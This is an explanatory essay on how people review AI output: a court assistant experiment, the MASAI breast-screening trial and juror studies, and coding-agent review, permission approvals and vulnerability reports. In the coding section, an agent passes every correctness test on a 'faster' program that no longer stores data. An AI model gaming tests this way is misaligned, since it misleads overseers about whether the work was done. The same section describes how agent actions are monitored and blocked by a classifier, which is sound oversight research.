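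Staying close to the source also has a drawback. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) found in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* that as text moved further from direct quotation, readers considered it more useful, but its citations supported less of it.

Like the security analysts' screenshots, the matched quotations are genuine but may not settle the question, and a page that the search missed may contradict them. Many defects also consist of something missing, which no quotation can prove. A quotation can show that a complaint states an address, but a reviewer still has to search the file to confirm that it contains no evidence for that address.

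### The experiment

The researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's research attorneys. They then randomly assigned the students to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student received 12 cases and had up to 10 minutes for each. Both groups used the same checklist and could read the full files. If time ran out, the website recorded any unanswered requirement as satisfied.

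The analysis covers 204 evaluations per group, about half of what 66 students with 12 cases each would produce. The paper does not explain the difference.

Students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and spent 25.9% less time on each. Both differences were statistically significant. The time fell from about 49 seconds per requirement to 37, or from nearly six minutes per case to a little over four, which is still slightly slower than the court's attorneys have to work.

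### Which errors the assistant prevented

The published rates are detailed enough to calculate the number of errors of each type. A wrong rejection in this table is a requirement that a student marked as not satisfied but that was satisfied according to the answer key.

| Requirement | Defects | Caught unaided | Caught with assistant | Wrong rejections unaided | Wrong rejections with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
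| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Amount matches the complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of ownership | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Proof of agreement to the debt | 0 | – | – | 10 | 4 |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | – | – | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 | 145 | 77 |

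The assistant reduced total errors from 167 to 91. Of the 76 errors it prevented, 68 were wrong rejections and only 8 were missed defects. After a wrong rejection, the plaintiff has to refile and the court has to review the case again. But the audit found the opposite problem at the court, which had granted every request in the sample. Reviewers who almost never reject a request have few wrong rejections to avoid, so they may not get most of the improvement the students did.

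Worledge and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that court staff might gain more from the assistant than the students did. Even unaided, the students were much readier to reject than the court was, which left less room for the assistant to help them catch defects.

As at the benefits office, average accuracy is a poor guide when defects are rare. A reviewer who marked everything as satisfied would have missed all 89 defects but scored 93.8%, slightly above the 93.6% of students who used the assistant. On the amount requested, the assistant barely changed accuracy, with 19 errors compared with 20 without it. But students who used it caught 17 of the 18 excessive requests, compared with 11 for those without it, and wrongly rejected five more requests. A court that wants to stop companies from collecting too much would probably accept that trade.

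The assistant did not help with every type of defect. The share of address defects that students caught fell from 0.68 to 0.63, but the difference was one evaluation out of 19. Both groups missed half of the defects in the chain of ownership, the record of each sale of the debt from one company to the next. A reviewer has to notice when a sale is missing from this record, but a list of genuine quotations about the other sales may look complete.

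These counts are small enough that removing a few cases can reverse a comparison. In an earlier version of *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), students with the assistant caught a smaller share of the defects in the written-off balance than unaided students did. After the researchers removed 12 of their 200 cases, the assisted group caught the larger share. The answer key is also uncertain, because the law students who prepared it agreed only moderately on the balance and the last payment date before the majority vote.

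### What the reviewers added

Stanford Law School describes the assistant as meant to "augment, not replace, human review". In the experiment, students working without the assistant were right 88.3% of the time, averaged over the seven requirements. The assistant alone was right about 92.7% of the time, and students using it 93.6%. The difference between the assistant alone and students using it was not statistically significant, and the assistant alone did better on the amount requested. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) likewise note, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, that there is little evidence that people and AI systems together outperform the better of the two alone.

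The students did not simply accept the assistant's recommendations, even though the gap was only one percentage point. The assistant made roughly 104 wrong recommendations, and the researchers report that students corrected most of them. Since the students still finished with 91 errors, about 40 or more of those must have come from overruling correct recommendations. Overall, the students added nearly as many errors as they removed.

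Students using the assistant also followed some wrong recommendations on cases that unaided students had judged correctly. This happened only a few times per requirement, but across the requirements, so the citations did not eliminate automation bias.

The paper doesn't report how many defects the assistant caught by itself, so readers can't tell whether the students helped to find defects or mainly dismissed false alarms.

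Another reason to keep a reviewer is that the assistant could repeat the same mistake across many cases, a risk that a test on 204 evaluations can't measure. Judge Karin Schwartz (2026), in *Can AI reduce the work it creates?*, supports tools of this type but warns that a court-wide tool would repeat a mistake far more consistently than a single judge would. If the assistant misread one debt buyer's standard form, it could do so in thousands of cases, whereas a person who opened the cited page might notice after a few. The researchers tested for one type of systematic error by changing the names in 155 cases to suggest a different race or gender. The assistant's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, though the test did not cover addresses or spending patterns.

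### Citations and explanations

Students received a recommendation, an explanation and quotations all together or not at all, so the experiment can't show that the citations themselves helped. Other studies have tested these separately.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. A model's explanation usually supports whatever answer the model gave, right or wrong, whereas a source exists independently and may contradict it. On this view, free-form explanations can do harm by making an answer more convincing without making it easier to check. Fok and Weld add that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the form of the explanation.

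Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with an AI system's answer visible. The answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the AI's answer | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
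| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People followed wrong answers more often than right ones in the first row because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, while sources did so only when it was right. When people had both explanations and sources, most of the protection that sources gave against wrong answers disappeared. The Default Assistant also provides both, but its quotations appear on the screen and come from the file under review, so a reviewer has less reason to skip them.

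In Kim and colleagues' study, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Explanations helped in one situation, when they contradicted themselves. Participants followed 69.7% of the wrong answers with an inconsistent explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one.

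Citations can also create false confidence. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave people chatbot answers with no citations, one or five, and made some of the citations random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even irrelevant ones, and less trust when they had checked the citations. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants also wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. Matching quotations to the file prevents invented citations, but a genuine but irrelevant quotation could still reassure a hurried reviewer.

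Making the evidence easier to reach seems to help. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, with the underlying documents one click away in the same window. Participants rated the documents the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less when the system also gave a written explanation.

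The benefit of citations also depends on what they are compared with. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people judged a chatbot's claims about data. They judged wrong claims to be less accurate when shown citations than when shown the underlying code or nothing. For correct claims, the researchers found no evidence that citations worked better than code.

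The closest comparison to court work is an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, which Worledge and colleagues summarise. AI highlighting of passages in legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither time nor quality. Unlike a summary, which a reader can use in place of the document, highlights direct the reader to it.

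### Trials inside the court

The students were new to this work and used the assistant in a single session. Staff who use it for months may learn where it fails or stop opening the citations. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study in the court, and Stanford University announced new funding in August to pilot and evaluate the assistant there (*AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*, 2026).

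The same court is already testing another tool, Learned Hand, on a harder task. It summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026), about half a dozen civil judges have access to it, and they must review and edit each draft before adopting it. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, objected that a draft greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position.

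His objection applies to the Default Assistant too, since its recommendation appears directly above the question the reviewer must answer. But a reviewer can compare a payment date with a quotation in seconds, while a judge has no equally quick way to check a draft ruling on a disputed motion. The court could ask staff to record their own answer before they see the recommendation, though they would probably lose much of the time the assistant saves them.

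For the year-long study, the most informative measure would be the share of defective requests that staff reject, not their average accuracy.

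## Breast screening in which software decides how many doctors look

Mistakes are better recorded in breast screening than in default judgments. If a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, misses a cancer, it will often grow until somebody diagnoses it, and a health service with good records can trace it back to the screening. Researchers in Sweden relied on this to test software that assigns one radiologist to most screening images and two to the rest. Their trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), included more than 100,000 women, and they published the final results in January 2026.

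The software is an image classifier, not an AI agent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the product, Transpara, as a convolutional neural network, a type of model that learns to recognise patterns in images. It analyses a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and produces a score and some marks. It doesn't choose what to look up, query other records or write a report. But it does examine the mammogram first, and women with low scores receive less human attention than they otherwise would. An agent that sorts security alerts or benefit claims divides work in a similar way. In MASAI, the researchers followed up the low-priority cases as well as the others.

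### One reader or two

In ordinary double reading, two radiologists examine every mammogram independently. A consensus conference may then settle the difficult cases, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme. Radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer, and many countries don't have enough radiologists. European guidelines still recommend two readers, because the second finds cancers the first misses. Even with two readers, screening in Germany found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016.

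In MASAI, Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists, according to Lund University, whose researchers led the trial. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so Transpara could not close a case on its own, unlike the phishing agent in Microsoft's product.

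This arrangement cut the number of readings by 44%, from two per mammogram to about 1.12, so roughly one mammogram in eight went to a second reader.

### What the trial found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. After a few exclusions, they analysed 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the double-reading group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so a large difference in the number found probably comes from how the radiologists read the images.

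The table combines figures from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) with the detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
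| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. It was 98.5% in both groups, so about 15 in every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm. The software helped radiologists find 29% more cancers without more false alarms.

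The advantage in detection took time to become clear. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Screening with AI support had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for ordinary reading. The difference just missed statistical significance, and at that stage the researchers claimed only that detection had not declined.

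The gain in sensitivity may partly reflect overdiagnosis, meaning the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Based on the published rates, screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, while about 82 and 93 interval cancers appeared later. The AI group therefore had roughly 65 more cancers in total, although the two groups should have started out about equal. Some of the difference must be cancers that women in the other group also had but that were not yet diagnosed. Some may also be overdiagnosis, which would raise the measured sensitivity without helping anybody. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive (they had grown into surrounding tissue) but had not reached the lymph nodes.

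The researchers tested the scores and the marks together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. The marks may have helped radiologists find cancers in the high-scoring group, while a few in the low-scoring group may have been missed because there was no second reader. A programme that used the scores to save time but left out the marks might not get the same results.

### Why "no worse" was the target

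A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin that the researchers fix in advance, whereas most trials test whether the new method is better. This design is sensible when the new method has some other advantage, such as needing fewer radiologists.

The MASAI researchers would accept AI-supported screening if they could be reasonably confident that its interval cancer rate was no more than 1.2 times the rate with ordinary screening. Given the rate in the ordinary screening group, a 20% increase would mean about 3.5 more interval cancers per 10,000 women. The observed ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its target because 1.18 is below 1.2.

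The study met its target narrowly. By a standard approximation that reproduces the published interval, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper end of the interval to about 1.21. The AI group had fewer interval cancers, so the narrow margin is not a sign that AI-supported screening is dangerous. The margin was narrow because interval cancers are rare. Even with over 100,000 women, the researchers had only about 175 to compare.

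The result also doesn't show that the software reduces interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. ecancer, a cancer news site, overstated the finding when it reported that AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following". Gommers told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the study "was not powered to show superiority", meaning it was too small to establish an improvement of this size. The AI group did have fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or more advanced ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive only.

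### How often the readers overruled the software

The steady rate of false alarms depended on radiologists being willing to ignore a high score. If one mammogram in eight scored 10, the highest score, about 6,400 women in the AI group received it. In the interim analysis, radiologists recalled 2.2% of women for further tests, which would be fewer than 1,200 women in the full group. Even if all of them had scored 10, radiologists cleared more than 5,000 other women with the same score.

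Nearly all those decisions were right. In the Norwegian study of different versions of Transpara, version 1.7, which MASAI used, had given a score of 10 at the previous screening in 45% of interval cancers. If the share was the same in Sweden, about 37 of the women whom the radiologists cleared despite a top score went on to have an interval cancer, which is fewer than one in a hundred. If the radiologists had recalled every woman with a top score, the recall rate would have risen from about 2% to 12%.

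A radiologist who correctly overrules the software gets no follow-up, but if the decision is wrong, the patient's lawyer can produce a file showing that the software had flagged the scan. Researchers have tested how much that file might influence a jury.

### Jurors who learn that the AI saw it

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues ran the main experiments. Their first, summarised in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), had 1,334 American adults read about two radiologists whose patients were suing them. One had missed bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient, and the other had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which led to a delay in treatment and the patient's death. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One made no mention of AI. The other four varied whether an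 AI system had detected the abnormality and whether participants learned how often the system made errors. These were the results for the brain case:

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its error rate | about 33% |
| AI detected the bleed | nearly 75% |

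The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so the differences come only from what participants read about the AI. Participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly for disagreeing with a correct AI than for missing the bleed with no AI involved. Agreeing with a wrong AI gave the radiologist little protection until participants learned what share of the AI's all-clears turn out to be wrong.

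Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to assume AI is always right, and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. This would explain why participants were so harsh when the AI had found the bleed. It explains less well why telling participants the AI's error rate helps a radiologist who agreed with it. Perhaps participants who learn that a generally reliable system sometimes misses a bleed find it easier to believe that a careful doctor could miss the same one.

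*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a second experiment, in which 282 participants read a version of the brain case where the AI had correctly flagged the scan. For half of them, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. For the other half, the radiologist read it twice, before and after seeing the AI's result, and found no bleeding either time. When the radiologist read the scan once, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read it twice.

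The result for a single reading is almost the same as in the first experiment, so the same team has in effect replicated the penalty for overruling a correct flag. With two readings, the share returned to about its level with no AI involved. Participants seem to have given the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion, although it was wrong both times and the patient suffered the same harm. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study did not explore their reasons.

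### A replication with treatment advice

Other research looks at doctors who accept or reject an AI's advice on treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports the original experiment, with 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeats it and adds German participants. Adding them matters because American juries decide whether a doctor was negligent, while German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

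Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system and then gave her either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. In every version, the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose she received.

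| Participants | Dose given | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| American public | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| American public | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German public | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German public | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In all six rows, the doctor fared better when the AI had recommended the dose they chose, and the difference was statistically significant in four. The largest difference was among the German physicians, who were the closest of the three groups to the experts a German court would appoint. They rated a nonstandard dose 0.76 points higher when the AI had recommended it.

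Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that fear of malpractice claims need not stop doctors from following AI advice, though some legal scholars had predicted it would. The results also suggest that doctors who reject the advice run a greater legal risk. The effects are modest, however, and every average rating was above the middle of the scale, so participants generally thought the doctor's decision was reasonable even when it went against the AI. The researchers also excluded nearly half of the participants from the two general populations because they had not finished the survey or had failed attention checks.

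### Mock verdicts and real cases

Researchers use invented cases because most malpractice claims settle privately, and those that reach court can take years. But participants in these experiments read a short text online and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts for both sides, see the scan and have to persuade each other. The patient's expert might show that the bleed was obvious, or the radiologist's expert might show that the AI flagged something else on the scan, and either could matter more than whether an AI was involved.

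The experiments also begin after a patient has been harmed. A doctor's overall legal risk depends on how often patients are harmed as well as on what jurors think afterwards, and Tacconelli and colleagues point out that their design measures only what jurors think. A radiologist with good software should miss fewer abnormalities and so face fewer lawsuits, even if each one is harder to defend. Each experiment used only one or two stories. The American jurors considered an emergency brain scan, not a routine mammogram, and most people in the MASAI trial's position would never come before an American jury.

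Mock verdicts may still affect real cases through settlements. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author of the second experiment, told Penn State that such findings are useful to a hospital deciding whether to settle. If lawyers on both sides expect jurors to be harsh on a radiologist who overruled a correct flag, the patient can demand a larger settlement.

### Overruling a correct flag

A radiologist who overrules a correct flag is in the weakest position of those tested, and the easiest protection is to overrule fewer flags. Grayson Baird, another co-author, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He added that this caution causes patients anxiety and unnecessary tests. In MASAI, it could have led to up to 5,000 additional recalls. The trial's false-alarm rate therefore holds only where radiologists feel free to disagree with the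 software.

Error rates might help preserve that freedom. On the figures above, about 19 in 20 women with a top score in MASAI had no cancer found within the trial's follow-up. A juror who knows this can see why a radiologist might clear a woman with a top score. But someone has to measure the rate first, and the hospital or the vendor is better placed to do so than an individual radiologist.

Another protection is for radiologists to read each mammogram without the software and then again with it, though this takes more time. It resembles having court staff record their own answer before they see the assistant's recommendation. If MASAI's radiologists had read every mammogram this way, and the second look had taken as long as the first, they would have done slightly more work than in ordinary double reading. A second look is probably much quicker, but some of the 44% saving would be lost.

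Researchers in another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the human opinion independent in a different way. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. When its score exceeded a set level, the mammogram went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. Radiologists saw the AI's flags only at the conference, so none of them could overrule a flag alone. But this arrangement doesn't relieve the shortage of radiologists, because it adds the AI to the two human readers.

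### Accepting a wrong all-clear

In the mock verdicts, a radiologist who agreed with an AI that missed the abnormality fared slightly better than one who missed it without AI, and much better if jurors knew the AI's error rate. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that nobody has yet tested whether reading twice helps in this situation.

The jurors' stories left out that a low score in MASAI also removed the second reader. In the Norwegian data, 55% of interval cancers had scored between 1 and 9, so under MASAI's rule only one radiologist would have looked at those mammograms. Some of the cancers were probably invisible at the time, but a second reader might have spotted others. If the radiologist who read the mammogram alone was careless, the patient can sue over that. But the screening programme decided that the radiologist would work alone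 when it chose the software and the score at which a second reader is added. The manager in the benefits office similarly chose which files nobody would read.

Patients may well direct their complaints at the programme. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that people were more likely to hold a hospital responsible, and to consider legal action, when something went wrong in care involving AI than in care from a physician alone. The reaction was weaker when physicians worked actively with the AI instead of simply relying on it.

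The programme's best defence would be the MASAI results, which are good evidence that giving most women one reader is reasonable, but they apply to version 1.7 of one product with the cut-off at 10. The Norwegian researchers found that a newer version, 2.1, gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, so fewer detectable cancers would go to a single reader. For interval cancers, the ones radiologists miss at screening, the figure was practically unchanged at 44.5%. A programme that installs such an update, or raises the cut-off to save more time, would have to check its own interval cancers to know whether the trial's results still apply.

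## Code written by agents and reviewed by people

A coding agent adds to people's work because they have to check each change it writes, whereas screening software doesn't change the number of mammograms a programme has to read. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which is a set of code edits with a short description. A colleague reads the edits, asks for corrections if necessary and approves them, and then somebody merges them into the shared code. The reviewer may be the only person other than the author who looks at the change before customers use it.

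### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 to study a medium-sized company that sells business software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer emailed the development staff a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for the coding tools Cursor and, later, Anthropic's Claude Code, and did not limit how much anyone used them.

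The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers who opened at least one pull request in a month opened an average of 21.2 in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. These figures include pull requests that were never merged. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose to 2.31 times its earlier level.

AI probably caused only part of the doubling in output. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they first used the tools, relative to colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept growing with use, to about 1.46 times the earlier level in the researchers' preferred model. The rest of the doubling includes the effects of company-wide changes that the researchers couldn't attribute to AI with this method. The exact size of AI's effect is uncertain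 because developers decided for themselves when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and bug fixes and new features increased faster than routine maintenance, so developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

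### Where the extra work went

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share checked by an AI reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%.

He and colleagues also separated reviews in which a person wrote a comment from silent approvals, in which the reviewer only clicked to accept. The table combines the published percentages with the growth in volume to estimate how the number of reviews changed, starting from 100 pull requests before the increase.

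| What a pull request received | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | about 146 |
| No human review | 11 | about 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers as a group commented on more pull requests than before, but there were also about 50% more reviewers, so the number per reviewer barely changed. The researchers also found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The company seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for close review, and nearly all pull requests beyond it were approved without comment or merged with no human review.

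The number of review comments is only a rough measure of attention. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to add, or an AI reviewer may already have raised the obvious points. Still, reviewers probably gave each pull request less thought than before, because they had twice as many and the typical one was nearly twice as long.

Late in the period, the company responded by sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so they no longer needed a human reviewer. Whoever chose the rule for selecting them is responsible for it, as with the benefits office's threshold. Responsibility for the silent approvals is less clear, because each one carries a reviewer's name but the company set a public target for output and none for review. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside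 the output target, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review.

### Why flat revert rates prove little

A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, whereas one might expect it to rise if weaker review had let many more defects through. The researchers also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%.

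He and colleagues read these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They are right, but for several reasons the figures are much weaker evidence that quality was maintained.

The first is that a company that ships twice as much at the same failure rate gives its customers twice as many failures. After allowing for differences between developers, the researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while all pull requests rose 1.8 times.

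Someone also has to notice a defect before anyone can revert the change that introduced it. Reviewers find some defects, as do colleagues who know that part of the code. When fewer people read the changes, a flaw that causes no visible failure can stay in place for months. Revert rates are therefore least informative about the defects that careful reading is best at catching, such as security holes or designs that will be hard to change later.

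Developers can also fix a defect without reverting anything. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, more than any other type, but the company's records don't show whether they fixed old faults or new ones. To look for a link with AI-written code, the researchers checked how often developers opened a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) within seven days of merging an AI-written change. Developers did this 5.3 percentage points more often than after merging other changes, but they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often. They therefore seem to have been busier in general, not especially likely to repair their own work. The test can't detect fixes made by someone else or after the seven days.

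A change can pass every check and still be wrong. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls this false acceptance. In one of its examples, a developer asked an agent to speed up a program that stores and retrieves values. The agent's version ran six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored anything. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program regenerated each value when asked. Nobody had written down that the program must store what users give it, because it seemed too obvious.

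Krentsel and colleagues argue that adding more AI reviewers doesn't remove this risk if they all work from the same incomplete requirements and tests. A person who knows what the program is for might see the problem at once. This is a reason to worry about a company where AI reviews 84% of changes and people comment on 21%, even if the AI reviewers are good at finding ordinary bugs.

### Approving an agent's actions while it works

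While a coding agent works, it asks its user for permission to run commands, some of which could delete files or send data elsewhere. People then review the finished pull request. The best figures on how people handle the permission requests come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and benefits if customers trust it with more.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

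The data fit that account but don't establish it. Manual approval is the default setting in this data, so some of the change may be people changing the setting to suit themselves. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. And many interruptions don't involve catching mistakes. In Anthropic's classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those proportions hold for experienced users, they corrected or informed the agent in roughly 3% of turns.

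Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a less favourable picture of manual approval. Users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for a whole task. This is partly because most commands are harmless, so even careful users would approve most of them. But the difference also suggests that users engage more with a plan, which they have an opinion about, than with a technical command that follows dozens of others.

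To find out how many approvals were careless, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. It allowed only 6 of the 143 commands that testers refused.

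These testers had no code of their own at risk, and people may be more careful with a company's live systems. Anthropic also designed the test, picked the commands and published the results to justify a change to its product. It doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing people in the same setting, and it is roughly what research on automation bias would predict.

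Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans. The classifier reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then tries another approach or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The user therefore sees a few exceptions instead of a long stream of requests. This is probably an improvement on a check that one person in seven performs, but the vendor now decides what is dangerous instead of the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

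### Who pays to check a vulnerability report

An employer can decide how much its staff produce, but open-source projects accept contributions from anyone and can't control how much arrives. Security reports are an especially heavy burden because a project can't safely ignore them. When a stranger reports a supposed flaw that attackers could exploit, a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to check whether it is real.

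Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. The project used to pay rewards for reports of genuine vulnerabilities, and people began using AI to write convincing but false ones. According to LWN, a news site covering free software, one report the project received in May 2025 included a faked debugger session (a record of a program's behaviour as it runs) and referred to a function that did not exist in curl. The session was only text, the kind of evidence that the university's security analysts had refused to accept.

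A worthless report takes its sender a few minutes but may take a maintainer hours. Rewards make this imbalance worse, because someone who sends twenty reports needs only one to succeed. Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day with a new account. Shaming some of them publicly helped a little. In January 2026, according to LWN, curl ended the rewards because there were too many worthless reports.

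The worthless reports then largely stopped, but the work of reviewing reports continued. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and that 15 to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, at or above the level before AI-written reports became common. More of the other reports also described real bugs. Ending the rewards can't explain all of this. The project had also moved away from the HackerOne reporting service and back again in March, and AI tools had become better at finding flaws.

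Good reports were also exhausting to review. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted on 26 May, Stenberg said that more than one report a day was arriving, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that they were typically detailed and long. Working through them took up almost all his days. At a confirmation rate of 15 to 16%, a maintainer has to investigate six or seven reports on average to find one vulnerability, and none of them is now obviously nonsense.

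Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a different experience in early 2026, when security researchers at Anthropic used a model to search Firefox for flaws. Their reports included small test cases that reproduced the faults. Such a test case is typically a short file that crashes the browser when opened. An engineer can run it and see within minutes whether the crash happens, without having to trust the person or model that wrote the report.

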